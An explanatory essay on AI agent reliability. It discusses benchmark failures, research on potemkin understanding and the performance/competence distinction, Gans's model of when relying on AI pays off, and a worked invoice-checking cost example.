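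Progress on the older tests of easy tasks supports the claim that failures are becoming rarer. In spring 2026, Google DeepMind's researchers collected hundreds of failures for Humanity's First Exam. By November, the best model answered about 98% of the exam's prompts correctly.

The claim about self-correction is more doubtful. Agents usually recover from errors that produce a message, but misreading a picture doesn't produce one, and an agent's confidence doesn't reliably show when it is wrong. Epoch AI found that top models scored only around 40% at matching labelled pieces of IKEA furniture to steps in the instructions. According to the newsletter, visual reasoning does lag behind reasoning about text.

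A defender can reply that noticing mistakes is a skill and should improve along with the others. Researchers could test this by hiding simple traps in long tasks and counting how often each generation of models falls into one and then recovers. There is already good evidence that failures on easy tasks are becoming rarer, but without such tests there is no good evidence that the remaining failures are harmless.

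### Reliability as a separate goal

In *New Paper*, the blog post that introduced their study of agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that poor reliability will hold back deployment unless developers work on it directly. In their terms, accuracy concerns how often a system fails, and reliability concerns how it fails. Humanity's First Exam takes a related view, separating a lack of ability from a failure to apply an ability consistently. Step-by-step reasoning made one Qwen3 model more accurate on MMLU but less consistent across rewordings, which gives this view some support.

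Rabanser and colleagues discuss ways they could be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they settled on it before running any experiments. Reliability may also stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, because users may tolerate a 1% error rate even if they can't predict the errors. The researchers reply that high-stakes unsupervised work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that language-model agents are on track to reach it.

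Finally, slow progress may still be fast enough. If reliability scores kept rising at the same rate, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. Rabanser and colleagues expect the rise to slow, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

An invented example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose a score rises from 0.80 to 0.85 in a year. If it keeps rising by 0.05 a year, it reaches 1 after three more years. But the score's distance from 1 has shrunk by a quarter, from 0.20 to 0.15. If that distance keeps shrinking by a quarter each year, the score is only about 0.94 after three years and takes more than 17 years to reach 0.999. Two years of agent scores are too little data to show which pattern holds.

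The objection about high accuracy is the hardest to answer in general, because the accuracy at which further improvement stops mattering depends on the consequences of a failure.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Other researchers think the failures show that the models lack something. François Chollet designed the ARC tests around the idea that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, and that success on familiar tasks is therefore weak evidence of it. This argument is much weaker now that GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 100% on games that came without instructions. Developers may have trained the model on similar games, and it did worse in the standard harness, but it clearly can work out unfamiliar rules under some conditions.

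The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a Yale Review essay that shares its title with Karpathy's post, that exams written for people rely on unstated assumptions, such as that the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. A system can also be right for the wrong reasons. One neural network classified skin lesions accurately, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often did. Mitchell also quotes OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said in 2023 that models learn about the world by predicting text. In autumn 2025, he said that they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

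*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the point about human exams. Exams can be short because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question can expose the error.

Let $f^*$ be the correct rule for deciding what counts as an example of a concept, and let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of all rules, right or wrong, that people might follow. A keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ for which

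$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{ for all } x\in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*.$$

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must therefore have understood the concept. This guarantee covers only the rules in $\mathcal{F}_h$, which are the ones a person might follow. A model might follow some other rule, answer all the keystone questions correctly and still make mistakes elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Russian legend.

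Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right, but they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of a concept and 40% when asked to edit one. They also misjudged about 28% of examples in a yes-or-no task, where guessing would be wrong half the time. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

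A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, fairly objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. The researchers doubled the error rates for the yes-or-no task only, so that guessing would score 1. The post complains about the doubling and mistakenly halves every rate, including two rates of 40% that had not been doubled. The post's author doubts that people would fail as often as the models did, but concedes that the study is some evidence of poor generalisation.

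Another weakness of the formal argument is that it treats each person as following a fixed rule without slips, when people who understand a concept still sometimes misapply it. Mancoridis and colleagues tried to address the concern that giving a definition is too easy a test of understanding by also requiring some correct classifications, which helped only modestly. But they then counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten more questions correctly. Someone who answers 95% of questions correctly, with independent errors, would pass that test only about 60% of the time.

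The researchers also tested whether models agree with themselves by asking each one to judge examples it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and the reasoning model o3-mini in under 2%, so at least this kind of incoherence can shrink a great deal. The study gives good reason not to take a model's success on human exams at face value. It is less convincing as proof that models don't understand, because a model can fail to use a concept for other reasons.

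### From a failure to a missing ability

Cognitive scientists distinguish between what a system knows (competence) and what it does when asked to use that knowledge (performance). A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows that the past tense of "swim" is "swam". Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should draw the same distinction before concluding anything from a machine's mistakes.

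A failure can come from an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them objects that seemed to float, the babies stared longer than they did at supported objects, which suggests that they expected the objects to fall. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

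Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fair: give machines human limitations, give people the machines' limitations, or give each a version of the task that suits it. One experiment took the second approach, using patterns of visual noise that image classifiers had confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The classifiers could only choose from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict, so the restricted choice of answers partly explained mistakes that had seemed alien.

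*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models, and *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites research showing that the side demands of a task can hide what a model is able to do. Several of the failures in earlier sections look different in this light:

| Failure | What happened when researchers changed the conditions | What it suggests |
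|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol could not get past the first level of a game | It completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning between moves | The ability was there |
| Models left Alice out when counting her brother's sisters | They included her when asked how many girls there were | They had the knowledge but didn't apply it |
| Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5% of ActiveVision | With programming tools, it solved 50.6% | Part of the failure remains |

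A model's failure at a task therefore shows that it lacks the ability only if the failure persists after a fair attempt to remove other obstacles. This rule needs a limit, because someone defending the model can always imagine one more obstacle. It is reasonable to ask defenders to name the obstacle, remove it and show that the model then succeeds.

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", or scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. A critic who judged models on Humanity's First Exam against a perfect human score would be doing this, since individual raters got about one answer in eleven wrong.

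Competence is the right thing to study for judging whether models are generally intelligent, but it matters little to a customer if the model still makes mistakes. An agent that deletes the wrong folder does the same damage whether or not it can identify the folder it must keep.

### What the user can see

Some researchers therefore focus on the conditions of use. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well models do on tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as formal proofs that a computer can check, and on open-ended ones, such as research programmes. In their trial, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading agents.

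An older case shows how a good test score can mislead buyers who use a tool under conditions different from the test's. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

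The economist Gans, whose bridge with uneven spans appeared earlier, works out when such a tool is worth using. In his model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI knows the right answer only at scattered points, on average $\lambda$ of them per unit of length. Between two known points, it has to estimate. The expected squared error, $\sigma^2$, is largest in the middle of a gap and averages one-sixth of the gap's length. The average gap is $1/\lambda$ long, but, as on the bridge, users spend more of their time in the long ones, so the gap around a random task is on average twice as long. The average squared error they face is therefore

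$$\frac{1}{6}\times\frac{2}{\lambda}=\frac{1}{3\lambda}.$$

A user who relies on an answer gains $1-\sigma^2/q$, where $q$ is the largest squared error that the user can tolerate. Refusing the answer gains nothing. Someone who can't tell good answers from bad ones has to accept or refuse them all, and should accept only if

$$q\ \geq\ \frac{1}{3\lambda}.$$

Someone who can see $\sigma^2$ for each task will rely on the AI only where $\sigma^2$ is below $q$, and will always gain something on average. A user who can tolerate only half the average squared error loses 1 per task by using the AI on every task, as much as a perfect answer is worth. Using it selectively yields a gain of 0.18, according to Gans's formulas. Better information about where a model fails can thus make a useless tool useful without any change to the model.

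In Gans's simplified model, more knowledge shortens the gaps but leaves them just as uneven. That conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that new points fall at random. Developers who find and fill the widest gaps would make the gaps more even as well as shorter.

Critics of this fourth position can object that "it depends on the use" is compatible with any result, and that conditions will matter less as models improve. Gans's threshold partly supports them, since a good enough model is worth using blindly. Defenders can reply that the threshold rises with the stakes, and that anyone can calculate it for a particular use.

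### Ten thousand invoices

Suppose a firm has to enter 10,000 invoices into its accounts, and a model reads 98% of them correctly, leaving 200 errors. The following costs are invented:

- A clerk who enters an invoice by hand costs $3 and gets 1% wrong.
- The model costs 5 cents per invoice.
- A person who checks the model's work costs $1 per invoice and catches 90% of errors.

Suppose the model can also flag doubtful invoices, and the 500 it flags contain 160 of the 200 errors. The table shows the total cost, including the cost of the remaining errors.

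| | Each error costs $10 | Each error costs $100 | Each error costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks enter everything | $31,000 | $40,000 | $130,000 |
| Model, no checks | $2,500 | $20,500 | $200,500 |
| Model, every invoice checked | $10,700 | $12,500 | $30,500 |
| Model, flagged invoices checked | $1,560 | $6,600 | $57,000 |

Full automation is cheaper than clerks as long as an error costs less than $295. With human checks, the model is cheaper than clerks in every column, so this firm mainly has to decide how much to check.

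Checking an invoice costs $1, so it pays when the chance of an error, times the chance of catching it, times the cost of the error, is more than $1. Without flags, every invoice has a 2% chance of being wrong, so checking pays once an error costs more than about $56. Nearly a third of flagged invoices are wrong, so checking those pays once an error costs more than $3.50. Only 0.4% of unflagged invoices are wrong, so checking them pays only if an error costs more than $264.

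These savings depend on how well the flags identify errors. If the model flagged 500 invoices at random, only about ten of them would contain errors. At $100 per error, checking those invoices would reduce the total cost from $20,500 to $20,100, while good flags would reduce it to $6,600. The weak confidence scores of current agents suggest that a firm should measure how many errors the flags catch before relying on them.

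The firm may not need flags if the errors are clustered. Suppose all 200 come from one supplier's 1,000 invoices because the model misreads that supplier's layout. A check of 300 random invoices would find about five errors, all from that supplier. If the firm then checked only the rest of that supplier's invoices, its total cost at $100 per error, including the sample, would be about $3,800, the lowest of all the options.

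At 99.9% accuracy, there would be ten errors, and checking every invoice would save money only if the average error cost more than about $1,100. Most firms could then stop checking, but not those that might make a very expensive mistake. If one misread account number sends $50,000 to a stranger, it adds $250 to the average cost of 200 errors, or $5,000 to the average cost of ten.
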